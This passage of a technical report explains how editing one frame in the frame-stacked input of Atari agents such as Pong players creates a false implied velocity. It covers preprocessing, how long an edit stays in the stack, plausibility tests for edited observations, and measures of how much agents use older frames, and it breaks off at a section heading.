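# Editing what an agent sees when it judges motion from several frames

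## How agents build their input from several frames

An agent is a program, usually a neural network, that receives pictures of a game or some other environment and picks an action for each. Reinforcement learning trains it by rewarding good outcomes. Observation editing is a way to find out what a trained agent responds to. The researcher changes one thing in the picture, leaves the rest alone, and checks whether the action changes. This is simple when the agent receives a single picture. But most agents that play video games receive several successive pictures at once, or a memory of earlier ones, and can compute speed and direction from the differences. Changing one picture then alters how things seem to move as well as where they are.

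The running example here is the Atari game Pong, in which two paddles, one at each side of the screen, move up and down and hit a ball back and forth. A player scores when the ball gets past the other paddle. A trained agent that plays well may be following the ball, or it may be following the opponent's paddle, which is nearly always at the same height as the ball because the game's program makes it chase the ball. Watching ordinary play does not show which one the agent follows. A tester therefore edits the picture to separate the two, for example by moving the ball up and leaving the opponent where it was, and checks which way the agent's paddle moves.

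Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) found evidence for this suspicion in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*. They ran a random player for 100,000 frames, recorded the vertical positions of the ball and the opponent every ten frames, and found a Pearson correlation of 99.6% between them. They then tested agents trained on normal Pong in a version where the opponent was invisible but still playing. The agents' scores fell to the level of random play. Importance maps, which mark the parts of a picture that most affect a network's output, had not revealed this problem, because they highlighted the ball and both paddles, as one would hope.

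Hiding the opponent's paddle is a crude test, since an agent that has never seen a screen without an opponent might fail for that reason alone. In a follow-up, *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2025) kept the opponent on the screen but froze it whenever the ball was travelling toward the agent. Pong scores run from −21 to 21. An agent trained with DQN, an algorithm that estimates the long-term value of each action, dropped from 19 to −15. One trained with PPO, another common algorithm, dropped from 18 to −15. Human players, who were not experts, went from −15 to −12, so the change had not made the game harder for people. An agent trained with a third algorithm, IMPALA, slipped only from 9 to 6, and the uncertainty ranges of its two scores overlap. Reliance on the opponent seems to be common among these agents but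 not universal, so each agent has to be tested separately.

### What a single frame leaves out

A Pong screen with the ball in the middle looks the same whether the ball is moving toward the agent or away from it, upward or downward. Hausknecht and Stone (2015) point out in *Deep Recurrent Q-Learning for Partially Observable MDPs* that the current screen shows the positions of the paddles and the ball but not the ball's velocity, and that a player needs the ball's direction to decide where the paddle should go.

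Reinforcement learning theory usually starts from a Markov decision process, a model in which the current state contains everything relevant to what happens next. For an Atari console, that state is 128 bytes of memory. The screen shows only part of it, so the environment is "partially observable". In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) trained the first deep networks to play Atari games from pixels. In principle, they treated the whole sequence of screens and actions so far as the state. This sequence keeps growing, which is awkward for a network with a fixed input size, so in practice they kept only the last four frames.

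Two frames are enough to estimate velocity roughly. If the ball is at height 40 in one frame and 46 in the next, it has moved six pixels in one time step. The speed and direction calculated this way are the ball's implied velocity. The 2024 paper by Delfosse and colleagues includes agents that receive lists of object coordinates instead of pixels. Those lists hold each object's current and previous position, and a fixed formula computes its velocity from the two positions. An agent that receives pixels must learn an equivalent of this formula from the images.

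### From raw frames to a stack of four

An emulator, a program that imitates the Atari console, produces 60 pictures, or raw frames, a second, each 210 pixels high and 160 wide. The agent receives only a processed version of these frames. The processing goes back to Mnih and colleagues, and *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (Castro, 2025) describes the version that is now the default.

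The first step is frame skip. The agent chooses an action and the software repeats it for four raw frames before the agent chooses again, so the agent makes 15 decisions a second. This was meant to save computation. Running the emulator takes far less computation than running the network, so an agent that decides on every fourth frame can play roughly four times as many games with the same computation.

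The software drops the first two of those four raw frames and merges the last two by keeping the higher of the two values for each pixel. This pixel-wise maximum guards against flicker. Some Atari games draw an object in one frame and omit it from the next, and Delfosse and colleagues report that the ball in Pong flickers too. An object missing from one of the two merged frames still appears in the result if the other frame contains it.

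After the merge, a bright object that moved between the two raw frames appears at both positions, so a fast ball looks slightly stretched along its path. The stretch shows the line of travel but not which way the ball is moving along it. An edit to the raw frames must also cover both of the merged ones. If a tester moves the ball only in the fourth raw frame, the third still has it in the old place, and the agent receives a picture with two balls. Edits to the first or second raw frame never reach the agent.

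Next the software turns the picture grey and shrinks it. Mnih and colleagues scaled it to 110 by 84 pixels and then cropped it to an 84 by 84 square around the playing area, because their graphics-card code expected square inputs. Delfosse and colleagues (2025) resize straight to 84 by 84, which squeezes the height more than the width. One pixel of the result covers 2.5 raw pixels vertically and about 1.9 horizontally, so a Pong paddle that is 16 raw pixels tall becomes about six pixels tall. If a tester paints directly on the small grey picture, a shift of one pixel there equals a shift of two or three pixels in the game.

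The grey square is one observation, which is what the environment delivers at one time step. The last step joins the four most recent observations into a frame stack, a block of 84 by 84 by 4 numbers. The newest and oldest observations in the stack are twelve raw frames apart, or a fifth of a second.

Researchers disagree somewhat about whether four frames are enough. Hausknecht and Stone considered the 49 Atari games from a 2015 study of DQN and could not identify one that remained partially observable with four frames. Castro, however, varied the frame skip and stack size for DQN on five games, found large effects on the scores, and concluded that the frames are best regarded as observations of a state that the agent never receives in full. The dispute hardly matters for a ball on a straight path, since two frames are enough to determine its course. For a tester, it matters more that the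 frame skip and stack size are settings that can differ between agents. The early Atari experiments repeated each action for five frames, as do some later ones, so the only safe source for the values is the code that trained the agent being tested.

### How the stack fills at the start of an episode

The network needs four frames, but only one exists when a game begins, so the usual solution is to fill the stack with copies of the first. Farama Foundation's *Source code for gymnasium.wrappers.stateful_observation*, part of the widely used Gymnasium library of training environments, does this by default, though the user can choose blank frames or a custom picture instead. In an older version, documented in Farama Foundation's *Source code for gymnasium.wrappers.frame_stack*, the stack also consists of identical frames after a reset.

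From then on, each new observation pushes out the oldest one. In *Experimenting with Input to the DQN*, a set of student slides about an agent that plays Ms. Pac-Man, Singh writes the sequence as 1111, 1112, 1123, 1234. The table below shows this sequence with the frame skip. In the table, o₁ is the first observation, s₁ is the first stack, and frame 0 is the raw frame on the screen at reset.

| Stack | Contents, oldest to newest | Raw frames in the newest observation |
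|---|---|---|
| s₁ | o₁ o₁ o₁ o₁ | 0 |
| s₂ | o₁ o₁ o₁ o₂ | 3 and 4 |
| s₃ | o₁ o₁ o₂ o₃ | 7 and 8 |
| s₄ | o₁ o₂ o₃ o₄ | 11 and 12 |
| s₅ | o₂ o₃ o₄ o₅ | 15 and 16 |

In s₁ nothing moves. In s₂ everything stays still for three frames and may then move. An agent trained with the default setting therefore sees, at the start of every episode, a motionless stack and then one in which motion may start abruptly. With blank padding, it would instead see objects appear after blank frames.

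Such stacks are rare, however. A game of Pong lasts at least 21 points, and Delfosse and colleagues estimate that the average point takes about 60 steps. That makes 1,260 decisions or more per game, of which three involve repeated frames. Even a motionless stack may not show a motionless ball, because the ball may not yet be in play when the first frame appears. Castro explains that most implementations begin each episode with a random number of idle actions, up to 30, so that the agent does not simply memorise one opening. If the software takes these actions before it fills the stack, the repeated frame can also differ between episodes.

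### How a network gets motion out of a stack

The network must detect motion by comparing frames, since it receives no separate number for speed. Its first layer consists of small filters, each a grid of weights that slides across the picture. In the design of Mnih and colleagues, each filter covers an 8×8-pixel patch in all four frames at once. A filter with positive weights on the newest frame and negative weights on an older one responds when something bright has just entered its patch. Combinations of such filters can respond to movement in a particular direction.

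Hausknecht and Stone checked what filters of this kind learn by collecting the frames that activated each one most strongly. Their network received ten frames instead of four and played a version of Pong in which the screen went blank at random half the time. Most filters in the first layer responded only to the paddle. Some in the second layer responded to the ball moving in particular directions, and nearly all in the third tracked the ball and paddle together, including deflections and the ball's velocity. Hausknecht and Stone suspected that the blank screens made these detectors less reliable than they would be in ordinary Pong. The result is a good reason to expect that a network with a frame stack uses the differences between frames, but it does not establish how much any one decision depends on them.

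### The observation and the agent input

It helps to keep two things apart that people often call by one name. The observation is what arrives from the environment at one time step. The agent input is everything the policy network, the part that chooses the action, receives for one decision. Hussenot, Geist and Pietquin (2020), in *CopyCAT*, write the relation between them as

sₜ = f(oₜ, o₁, …, oₜ₋₁)

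where oₜ is the newest observation, o₁ to oₜ₋₁ are all the earlier ones, and sₜ is the agent input. The function f stands for whatever the agent does to turn its history into an input. For the standard Atari agent f simply keeps the last four observations and discards the rest, so sₜ consists of oₜ, oₜ₋₁, oₜ₋₂ and oₜ₋₃.

Of the four frames in the input sₜ, only the newest, oₜ, comes from outside the agent. The other three are already in its store, so Hussenot and colleagues conclude that changing the whole input amounts to writing into the agent's memory of past observations. A researcher who has the agent on their own computer can do this easily, because the store is an ordinary list of frames. Editing oₜ changes only the latest frame from the game, whereas editing sₜ can also change the record of earlier ones. Editing oₜ alone therefore produces a mixed stack, with one edited frame and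 three unedited ones. An edit can be one-off, changing the observation at a single time step, or sustained, making the same change to every observation from some step on.

A recurrent agent replaces the stack with a learned memory. At each step it receives one observation and a hidden state, a list of numbers carried over from the previous step, and uses them to compute an action and a new hidden state. Hausknecht and Stone built one from a standard DQN by giving it a single 84 by 84 frame per step and replacing one of its later layers with an LSTM, a layer designed to hold information over time. On nine ordinary Atari games it did about as well on average as the version with stacked frames. The early filters can't detect motion in a single frame, so the recurrent layer has to, and individual units there did respond to events such as the ball bouncing off a wall or getting past the agent.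 In the formula, f now depends on the entire episode instead of four steps. The past is also harder to edit, because the hidden state contains no picture of a ball that a tester could move.

Edits come in two kinds. An observation edit changes the pixels the agent receives but not the game itself. If the tester draws the ball twenty pixels higher, the real ball continues on its old path, and the score depends on the real ball. A simulator edit changes the game's own variables and lets the game draw new frames from them. The frozen opponent was a simulator edit. Delfosse and colleagues found the memory cell that holds the ball's horizontal speed and, whenever its value meant that the ball was approaching the agent, overwrote the opponent's vertical position with its previous value. The altered game then determined everything on the screen, including where the ball went next. An observation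 edit is quicker and needs no knowledge of the console's memory, but the tester, rather than the game, must keep successive frames consistent. If the tester moves the ball only in the newest frame, the stack shows the ball jumping.

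## What an edit to one frame implies about motion

Suppose the ball moves right at 3 pixels per time step, so its horizontal positions in a stack of four frames, oldest first, are 30, 33, 36 and 39. The tester then moves the ball 20 pixels to the right in the newest frame. The positions are now 30, 33, 36 and 59, so the ball appears to jump 23 pixels in the last time step.

The tester meant to change only where the ball is, but the four positions no longer agree on a speed. Between the last two frames the ball covers 23 pixels in one step, while between the first two it still covers 3. A network might also combine all four frames. A simple stand-in for that is the straight line that best fits the four positions by least squares. Its slope is

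v = 0.3(x₄ − x₁) + 0.1(x₃ − x₂)

where x₁ is the oldest position and x₄ the newest. The original stack gives 3 and the edited one gives 9, because each pixel of shift in the newest frame adds 0.3 to the fitted speed. The real ball, meanwhile, is still moving at 3.

The table below starts from the drawn position, 59, and shows where the ball would go at each speed.

| Basis for the speed | Pixels per step | Position five steps later | Steps to the right edge |
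|---|---|---|---|
| Last two frames | 23 | 174 | about 1 |
| Line fitted to all four frames | 9 | 104 | about 2.7 |
| Real speed | 3 | 74 | 8 |

The frame is 84 pixels wide, so the first two predictions put the ball outside it. They also leave the agent much less time. At 15 decisions a second, eight steps take about half a second and one step takes a fifteenth of a second. If the agent's paddle suddenly speeds up or stops following the ball, the cause may be the implied velocity rather than the new position.

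A vertical edit, which a tester would use to separate the ball from the opponent's paddle, can mislead even more. The arithmetic is the same, except that the ball bounces off the walls. Suppose the same four numbers are heights and, for simplicity, the walls are at the edges of the frame, at 0 and 83. At 3 pixels per step, the ball is at 74 five steps later. At 9 it has bounced once and is at 62, and at 23 it has bounced twice and is at 8, near the opposite wall. An agent that predicts where the ball will arrive could then move its paddle away from the drawn ball, and the tester could wrongly conclude that the agent ignores the ball.

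We can't tell from the stack alone which of these estimates, if any, a network has learned. *LICORICE* (2024), which describes a method for building agents around human-readable concepts, defines the ball's velocity in a four-frame Pong input from the first two frames. Under that definition, the edit leaves the speed at 3. The paper also defines the paddle's acceleration from the first three frames and its jerk, the change in acceleration, from all four. For the edited ball, these definitions give an acceleration of 0 and a jerk of 20. So one edit can leave some motion features unchanged and push others far outside their normal range.

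### How long the edit stays in the stack

The edited frame stays in the stack for several decisions, until newer frames push it out. The next table shows a one-off edit at step t and a sustained edit starting at the same step, assuming the real ball hits nothing in the meantime.

| Step | Stack, one-off edit | Differences | Fitted speed | Stack, sustained edit | Differences | Fitted speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
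| t | 30, 33, 36, 59 | 3, 3, 23 | 9 | 30, 33, 36, 59 | 3, 3, 23 | 9 |
| t+1 | 33, 36, 59, 42 | 3, 23, −17 | 5 | 33, 36, 59, 62 | 3, 23, 3 | 11 |
| t+2 | 36, 59, 42, 45 | 23, −17, 3 | 1 | 36, 59, 62, 65 | 23, 3, 3 | 9 |
| t+3 | 59, 42, 45, 48 | −17, 3, 3 | −3 | 59, 62, 65, 68 | 3, 3, 3 | 3 |
| t+4 | 42, 45, 48, 51 | 3, 3, 3 | 3 | 62, 65, 68, 71 | 3, 3, 3 | 3 |

A stack of k frames holds each observation for k decisions, so a one-off edit at step t appears in the stacks from t to t+k−1. These k stacks (four here) are all mixed, because each also contains k−1 unedited frames. The ball appears to jump forward by 23 pixels and then back by 17 when the real position returns. In the last mixed stack, the fitted speed is negative, as if the ball were moving away from the agent, although the three newest frames are unedited.

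Under a sustained edit, the stack at step t+j contains j+1 edited frames, so it is mixed for j from 0 to k−2. This gives k−1 mixed stacks, or three for a stack of four. The jump back comes only if the tester switches the edit off, which produces another k−1 mixed stacks. An edit that lasts n steps affects n+k−1 stacks, of which n−k+1 consist entirely of edited frames, or none if n is smaller than k. A fully edited stack of four therefore requires an edit that lasts at least four steps.

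These counts depend on where in the software the edit happens. If the tester changes only a copy of the stack just before the network receives it, a one-off edit affects one decision. If the tester stores the edited frame, it affects four. Many test scripts would look almost the same in both cases, so printing the ball's position in a few successive stacks is a useful check. A recurrent agent has no such fixed limit, since its hidden state can carry the effect of one frame for much longer.

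### Double images and uneven steps

So far the ball has been a point with one position per frame, but each observation in the standard Atari pipeline merges two raw frames. *JAXtari* (Delfosse, Emunds et al., 2026), a rewrite of more than 45 Atari games to run on graphics processors, keeps this pipeline.

The two raw frames merged into each observation are one frame apart, while successive observations are four frames apart. A moving ball therefore appears twice in one observation, offset by about a quarter of the distance it covers per step. At 3 pixels per step the offset is 0.75 pixels, which shows up as a slight blur or stretch. At 23 pixels per step it would be almost 6 pixels, enough to show two separate balls or one long streak. If the tester cuts the ball out of the newest frame and pastes it 20 pixels further on, its position implies a fast ball but it keeps the stretch of a slow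 one. If the tester draws a clean new ball, it has no stretch at all, like an object at rest. In both cases the newest frame is inconsistent with the older ones, and the ball's shape in that frame is also evidence against the higher speed.

However, real objects do not always leave a double image. A flickering object that the game draws only in every second raw frame appears once in the merged picture, whatever its speed. A slow ball can also land on the same pixels in both frames. *Architecting and Visualizing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* (2021) reports this for a Pong agent whose input was the difference between two frames. The ball's two images cancelled out, so it disappeared from the input until the developers skipped several frames between decisions. The tester should therefore compare a pasted ball with genuine balls of similar speed in the same game, rather than rely on a general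 rule about blur.

Frame skip also makes real motion less regular than a steady 3 pixels per step. If a ball at 82 moves 3 pixels toward a wall at 83, it travels one pixel to the wall and two back, so the next observation shows it at 81. The difference is −1, although its speed never changed. Some environments also vary the skip. *Criticality-Based Varying Step-Number Algorithm for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses a version of Pong in which each action lasts two, three or four frames at random, so the example ball would cover 1.5, 2.25 or 3 pixels per step. Bounces and shorter skips can make a step look too small, but neither can make a 3-pixel step look like 23 pixels.

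### What an edit can contradict

A jump is only one way an edited frame can clash with the agent's other input. Video models make similar mistakes without any editing, so labels from research on generated video are useful here. *LongWM-Bench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines 25 labels for errors in interactive worlds that neural networks generate frame by frame. One of them, "impossible motion", covers teleportation, implausible acceleration and sudden changes in a single object's position. A separate label covers abrupt jumps of the whole scene. Most observation edits move one object and leave the background unchanged, so they belong under "impossible motion".

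An edit can imply an impossible speed, as in the 23-pixel example, but the tester has to know how fast the ball can go to call it impossible. In the simulated Pong in *MotionJEPA* (2026), the ball's horizontal speed increases with each hit, up to a maximum. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, the ball accelerates as more bricks disappear, according to *IxDRL* (2023). The tester can record the largest step in many ordinary games and compare the edit with that. If the largest step were 6 pixels, the tester could move the example ball forward by at most 3 pixels in the newest frame without exceeding it. Even then, the ball would appear to double its speed without hitting anything. An edit can also imply an impossible path. In Breakout, moving the ball from below an unbroken wall to the space above it implies that the ball passed through solid bricks.

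**Appearance or disappearance.** If the tester erases the Pong ball from the newest frame while it is halfway between the paddles, the ball seems to vanish. *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (2025) distinguishes two principles that developmental psychologists have studied in infants. Object permanence means that things do not materialise or vanish, and continuity means that they do not teleport. This distinction is hard to draw from pixels alone. When the tester moves the ball from 39 to 59 in the newest frame, the stack does not label it as the same ball that was at 36 in an earlier frame, so the edit could equally well show one ball vanishing and another appearing. If the tester forgets to erase the original at 39, the frame contains two balls, which Pong never shows.

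An edit can show movement that conflicts with the agent's action, as when the agent chooses to stay still and the tester moves its paddle up. A standard Atari network cannot detect this conflict directly because its input contains frames but not actions, though an agent that also receives its last action can. Even then, the movement may be possible. The 2022 version of Pong with the random skip carries out the chosen action with probability 0.75 and otherwise repeats the previous one, so a paddle sometimes keeps moving after the agent has chosen to stop. Delfosse and colleagues switch these repeats off in JAXtari's standard set-up, which makes the same picture impossible.

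If a tester removes a row of bricks in Breakout but leaves the score as it was, the resulting picture could not occur in play, because every broken brick earns points. The network can detect the mismatch only if preprocessing keeps the score. *OCAtari* (2023) lists the score among the visible objects in both Pong and Breakout, but *Visual Rationalizations in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Atari Games* (2019) says that reducing the picture to 84 by 84 pixels removes the score in most games. This is true of pipelines that crop to the playing area, as Mnih and colleagues did. Pipelines that shrink the whole screen keep the score, if only as a few grey pixels.

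Such conflicts need not involve motion. In *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018) tested an agent on Amidar, a game in which the player fills in line segments by walking along them. They started the game with one segment already filled, which could never happen in ordinary play. The agent's reward fell by an order of magnitude, even though the change left it slightly closer to finishing the level.

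The Pong test necessarily includes the reverse, a cause without its effect. If the ball were really 20 pixels higher, the opponent's paddle would move up to follow it. In the edited frames, the paddle still follows the real ball, which the agent no longer sees. The test is meant to separate the ball from the paddle, so the tester can't remove this mismatch, and sustaining the edit doesn't remove it either. After three mixed stacks, the drawn ball moves smoothly again at 3 pixels per step, but the paddle still doesn't follow it. When the real ball bounces off the bottom wall, the drawn ball turns around 20 pixels above the wall. The count k−1 covers only the jump at the start of the edit, not these later mismatches.

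Some agents receive speed or direction as a separate input. *MinAtar* (Young and Tian, 2019) provides five simplified Atari games on a 10 by 10 grid, with a separate layer for each kind of object. Its version of Breakout has a "trail" layer that marks the ball's previous cell, so a single observation shows the ball's direction. In its version of Freeway, a game about crossing a road, five trail layers also encode how often each car moves. If a tester moves the ball in Breakout without updating the trail, the two layers disagree within one observation.

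JAXtari can supply pixels and a list of object positions and velocities at the same time. If only the pixels are edited, the frames imply a velocity of 23 while the list still contains 3. This mismatch cannot occur for an agent that computes velocity from the listed positions by a fixed formula, like the object-based agents in the first Pong experiments. Editing a position also changes that agent's velocity input to 23, so the agent receives the wrong speed explicitly.

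### Jumps that belong to the game

Games also break the rules of smooth motion. In MotionJEPA's Pong, the ball returns to the centre after a goal. A Breakout clone in the symposium proceedings *Artificial Intelligence* (2019) puts the ball and paddle back in the middle at the start of each new life. In MinAtar's Freeway, cars that reach one edge of the screen reappear at the other, and a player hit by a car goes back to the bottom. Some jumps replace the entire picture. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the background changes when the player walks into another room, and the object lists compared in OCAtari include a room number for both games.

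An agent trained on these games has therefore received stacks with very large differences. Real jumps differ from edited ones in the events that accompany them. When the Pong ball returns to the centre, it has just passed a paddle, and a score has gone up. When an edit makes the ball leap from 36 to 59 in open play, neither has happened. An agent might even treat the leap as the start of a new point and react as it normally would to one, although no point has started. So a filter that rejects every large difference would throw out genuine stacks, while one that accepts every jump size found in ordinary play would let the edit through.

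Changing the game instead of the picture does not by itself remove the problem. Delfosse and colleagues provide JAXtari with modifications that run after each game step and can move an object instantly. If a tester uses one to put the real ball at 59, the following frames show it at 62, 65 and 68. The stacks are the same as under the sustained edit, including the three mixed ones at the start, but the later bounces and the opponent's movements will fit the ball's new path.

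### Four tests for an edited observation

*Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives separate formal definitions for several things a tester might mean by a "plausible" edit. It uses the word "state" for the picture at one time step, which this report calls an observation, and sets the history length to k = 4.

- A state is **valid** if some policy, meaning some way of choosing actions, can reach it from the start of the game with a probability above zero.
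- It is **realistic** if its pixel distance to the nearest valid state is at most a threshold δ₁. The distance is the square root of the summed squared differences between pixels.
- It is **history-aligned** if, given the last k observations, the probability that the game produces its nearest valid state next is above zero.
- The observations are **trajectory-faithful** if the pixel distances between what the agent received and what was really there, added up over the last k observations, come to at most a threshold δ₂.

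Taken by itself, the frame with the ball at 59 is valid, since the ball passes through that position in many games. It is therefore also realistic, because its distance from the nearest valid frame is zero. A frame with a cleanly drawn ball, without its double image, may not match any valid frame exactly, but it will be close enough to count as realistic under most thresholds. Neither test uses the older frames.

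The edited frame fails the history test because the four observations before it show the ball at 27, 30, 33 and 36, and no action can move it to 59 in one step. At the next step, the test requires a probability conditional on the history 30, 33, 36, 59, which is undefined because that history never occurs. Under the sustained edit, the test is defined again at step t+4, when the history is 59, 62, 65, 68. The next position, 71, follows from that history, so the observation is aligned with what the agent has received.

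Let D be the pixel distance caused by moving one ball. At step t, the trajectory faithfulness sum covers only the earlier, genuine observations, so it is zero, and the edit passes the check just when its motion is most clearly impossible. If the edit is sustained, the sum then rises by D per step to 4D and stays there.

| Test | One-off edit, step t | Sustained edit, step t+4 |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | yes | yes |
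| Realistic | yes | yes |
| History-aligned | no | yes, until the real ball hits something |
| Trajectory-faithful | yes, the sum is 0 | only if δ₂ is at least 4D |

For the Pong question, alignment matters more than faithfulness, because the tester wants to show the agent a history that is false but could have happened. Shifting the ball in all four frames, to 50, 53, 56 and 59, would immediately give an aligned history.

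Pixel distance is also a poor measure of what matters in this game. If the ball covers n pixels and differs from the background by c grey levels, moving it changes 2n pixels by c each, so the distance is D = c√(2n). The length of the move does not affect D, as long as the old and new positions do not overlap. A ball of two pixels with a contrast of 100 gives D = 200, whether it moves 5 pixels or 50. Brightening all 7,056 pixels of the frame by three levels out of 255, which hardly anyone would notice, gives D = 252. For the same reason, it matters whether a tester applies the definitions to one frame or to the whole stack. The stack 30, 33, 36, 59 is not valid, but it differs from the real one only in the position of the ball in one frame, so any threshold of 200 or more would class it as realistic.

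History alignment has its own weakness, which is that it accepts any picture with a probability above zero given the history. How many pictures this rules out depends on how random the environment is. Young and Tian point out that the original console is deterministic, so in an unmodified game very few pictures besides the true one can follow a given history. Randomly repeating actions makes many more possible, including some that almost never occur. Suppose a paddle is moving up, the agent chooses to stay still four times in a row, and each time the game repeats the old action with probability 0.25. The paddle keeps moving throughout in one case out of 256. An edit showing this passes the test, but the agent will have had little practice with it.

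Witty and colleagues use a stricter definition, under which a state is reachable only if some policy encounters it with a probability above a small threshold α. They also separate the states that the agent's own policy encounters this often from those that only other policies do. A Pong state with the ball high on the screen and the opponent far below it might seem possible, but a trained agent may hardly ever have encountered it because the opponent tracks the ball so closely. The baseline agents in JAXtari train for 10 million steps, so each has about a 1% chance of ever encountering a situation that arises once in a billion steps.

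## How agents respond when frames disagree

A false speed can mislead an agent only if the agent uses its older frames. An agent that acts on the newest frame alone would treat the 20-pixel edit as a change of position, and the mixed stack would not mislead it. So a tester needs to know how much an agent relies on its older frames before asking how it reacts to a contradictory one.

### How much the older frames matter

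Dann, Hofmann and Nowozin (2016), in *Memory Lens*, estimated this from recorded play, without changing anything the agent received. Their measure comes from information theory. The entropy H of a quantity is the uncertainty about it, in bits. The mutual information I between two quantities is the amount by which knowing one reduces the uncertainty about the other. Let Aₜ be the action at step t, Xₜ the newest frame, and Zₜ₋₁ the frame, action and reward of the step before. Then

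M₁ = I(Aₜ; Zₜ₋₁ | Xₜ) = H(Aₜ | Xₜ) − H(Aₜ | Xₜ, Zₜ₋₁)

is what the previous step adds to a prediction of the action for someone who already has the newest frame. M₂ is what the step before that adds on top, and so on back in time. M₀ is the information in the newest frame alone, which requires no memory.

Suppose the Pong ball is at mid-height, equally likely to be moving up or down, and the agent always moves its paddle in the ball's direction. The newest frame leaves one bit of uncertainty about the action, and the previous frame removes it, so M₁ is one bit. For an agent that aims at the ball's current height, M₁ is zero.

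Dann and colleagues trained DQN agents on 49 Atari games for 50 million steps each and recorded 10,000 games per agent. Estimates of memory use can be above zero by chance, so they replaced the recorded actions with random ones drawn from the agent's overall action frequencies, recomputed the measure, and repeated this 100 times. They counted an estimate as significant only if it reached the 95th percentile of these random results. Memory use differed sharply between games, and in most of them the older frames added nothing significant.

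The networks in those games may still have used the older frames. If the ball in the recorded games always happens to be rising when it passes mid-height, the newest frame predicts the action perfectly and M₁ is zero, even if the network still works out the direction from the older frames. Dann and colleagues prove that the sum of M₁, M₂ and the later terms is a lower bound on the memory, in logarithmic units, that any agent with the same behaviour must have. A positive value therefore shows that the agent has memory, but a zero is compatible with heavy use of older frames that happen to be redundant in normal play. Editing the frames breaks this redundancy, and Dann and colleagues suggested manipulating the observations as a next step.

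Such, Madhavan and colleagues (2018), in *An Atari Model Zoo*, compared the average size of the networks' first-layer filter weights on each of the four frames. Agents trained with DQN, Rainbow, Ape-X and A2C, which all adjust their weights by following gradients, had the largest weights on the newest frame. Agents from two evolutionary algorithms, which mutate networks at random and keep the best, did not. One of the evolutionary algorithms also penalises large weights, so a weight penalty alone can't explain the difference. Such and colleagues suggest that the newest observation influences the gradients more than older ones do.

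An agent may still detect motion even if its filters put small weights on older frames. Such and colleagues report that filters often repeat a similar pattern across the four frames, fainter in the older ones. A filter like that adds the frames together, so a moving ball would leave a fading trail in its output, and later layers could use the trail's brighter end to detect the direction of motion.

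The two measures agree better than chance. Such et al. ranked 55 games by the ratio of DQN's weights on the three older frames to its weights on the newest. Three of their top four games were among the eight in which Dann et al. had found memory use, as were six of the top twelve. If eight of 49 games use memory, a random ranking would put about 0.7 of them in the top four and two in the top twelve. But neither study changed a frame to test whether a decision depended on it.

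Researchers have also compared agents trained with and without a history of frames. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019) introduced a set of games with randomly generated levels. In most of these games, agents given four frames did about as well as agents given one, but in a few the results differed noticeably. In Atari games, however, Castro found that the number of stacked frames matters a lot.

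An agent that needs a history may still fail to learn to use it. *Learning Suffers More Than the Policy Class Under Partial Observability* (2026) describes a control problem with a hidden quantity that the agent can estimate only from past measurements. The researchers trained PPO agents on the last 32 measurements, which were enough to estimate it. The benefit of stacking these measurements depended on the implementation. At two settings of the learning algorithm, the median results of five such agents were indistinguishable from those of agents without any history.

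*HAMLET* (Koo, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reports that most vision-language-action models, which control robots from camera images and written instructions, use only the current observation, so they have no older frames to misread. Adding a small memory to one of these models brought its average success rate to 76.4% on real-world tasks that depend on the past, surpassing the original model by 47.2%. In *End2Race* (2025), developers removed the history from a racing policy by replacing its recurrent layer with a network that received only the latest laser scan. The car drove faster and overtook more often, but much less safely, so measuring speed alone would not have shown that the history was useful.

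### Models that encode position but not speed

A network can represent where things are very accurately without representing how fast they move. *Frozen in a Frame* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, October 2026) demonstrated this for joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs), which learn to predict how a scene will change. An encoder turns each frame into a list of numbers, called an embedding. A predictor then uses the current embedding and the chosen action to predict the next frame's embedding.

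Zhang and colleagues used linear probes to test published models on four benchmarks. A linear probe is a weighted sum of the embedding's numbers, fitted to match a known quantity such as position. Its score, R², is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for always guessing the average. Probes for position scored about 0.94 to 0.98. Probes for velocity scored between −0.0006 and −0.0026 on single frames, as expected, since a sharp still picture doesn't show speed. But they also failed when given three successive embeddings together, scoring between −0.0018 and −0.0048.

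That second failure is surprising, because subtracting one position from the next should give the speed. The positions may be too imprecise for this, since an R² of 0.95 leaves a typical error of about 22% of the position's standard deviation, which may well be larger than the movement between two frames. The choice of benchmark may also be a reason, because the default settings in at least one of the four damp motion so heavily that objects hardly coast and speed matters little.

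Zhang and colleagues therefore built environments in which speed does matter, and ran what they call the kill experiment. They set up two situations in which each object has the same position but moves in the opposite direction, so the current frames are identical pixel for pixel. They ran the physics backward to get a valid history for each. The model then predicted what would happen next in each situation, with no further input. The next table gives the gap between the two predictions divided by the gap between the two actual outcomes. A value of 1 means the gaps are equally large, and 0 means the model made the same prediction twice. The ratio measures only the size of the gap, so it can be high even when the predicted directions are wrong.

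| Environment | Model with one frame | Model with three frames | Model with a separate motion code |
|---|---|---|---|
| InertiaBall (a free-moving ball) | 0.000 | 0.894 | 0.662 |
| Pendulum | 0.000 | 1.117 | 1.071 |
| CartPole (a pole balanced on a cart) | 0.000 | 0.208 | 1.152 |

The zeros in the first column must be there because identical inputs give identical outputs. The second column is more relevant to Atari agents. All three of its models received three frames, but the CartPole model separated the two histories by only a fifth of the true amount. The last column is for a model that Zhang and colleagues designed to compute differences between frames explicitly. They also used the models to plan movements that had to stop at a target. In Pendulum, the one-frame model ended 0.647 from the target on average, and the model with the motion code ended 0.292 from it. The one-frame model's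 corrections there were worse than doing nothing.

The motion code's layers contain no constant terms, so the velocity it computes is exactly zero when all the frames are identical. Copying one frame into the whole history therefore gives this model the information that everything has stopped, rather than withholding information about speed. An ordinary Atari network has no such guarantee built in, but it may also treat a frozen history as evidence that nothing is moving.

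### Reversing, freezing, shuffling and blanking older frames

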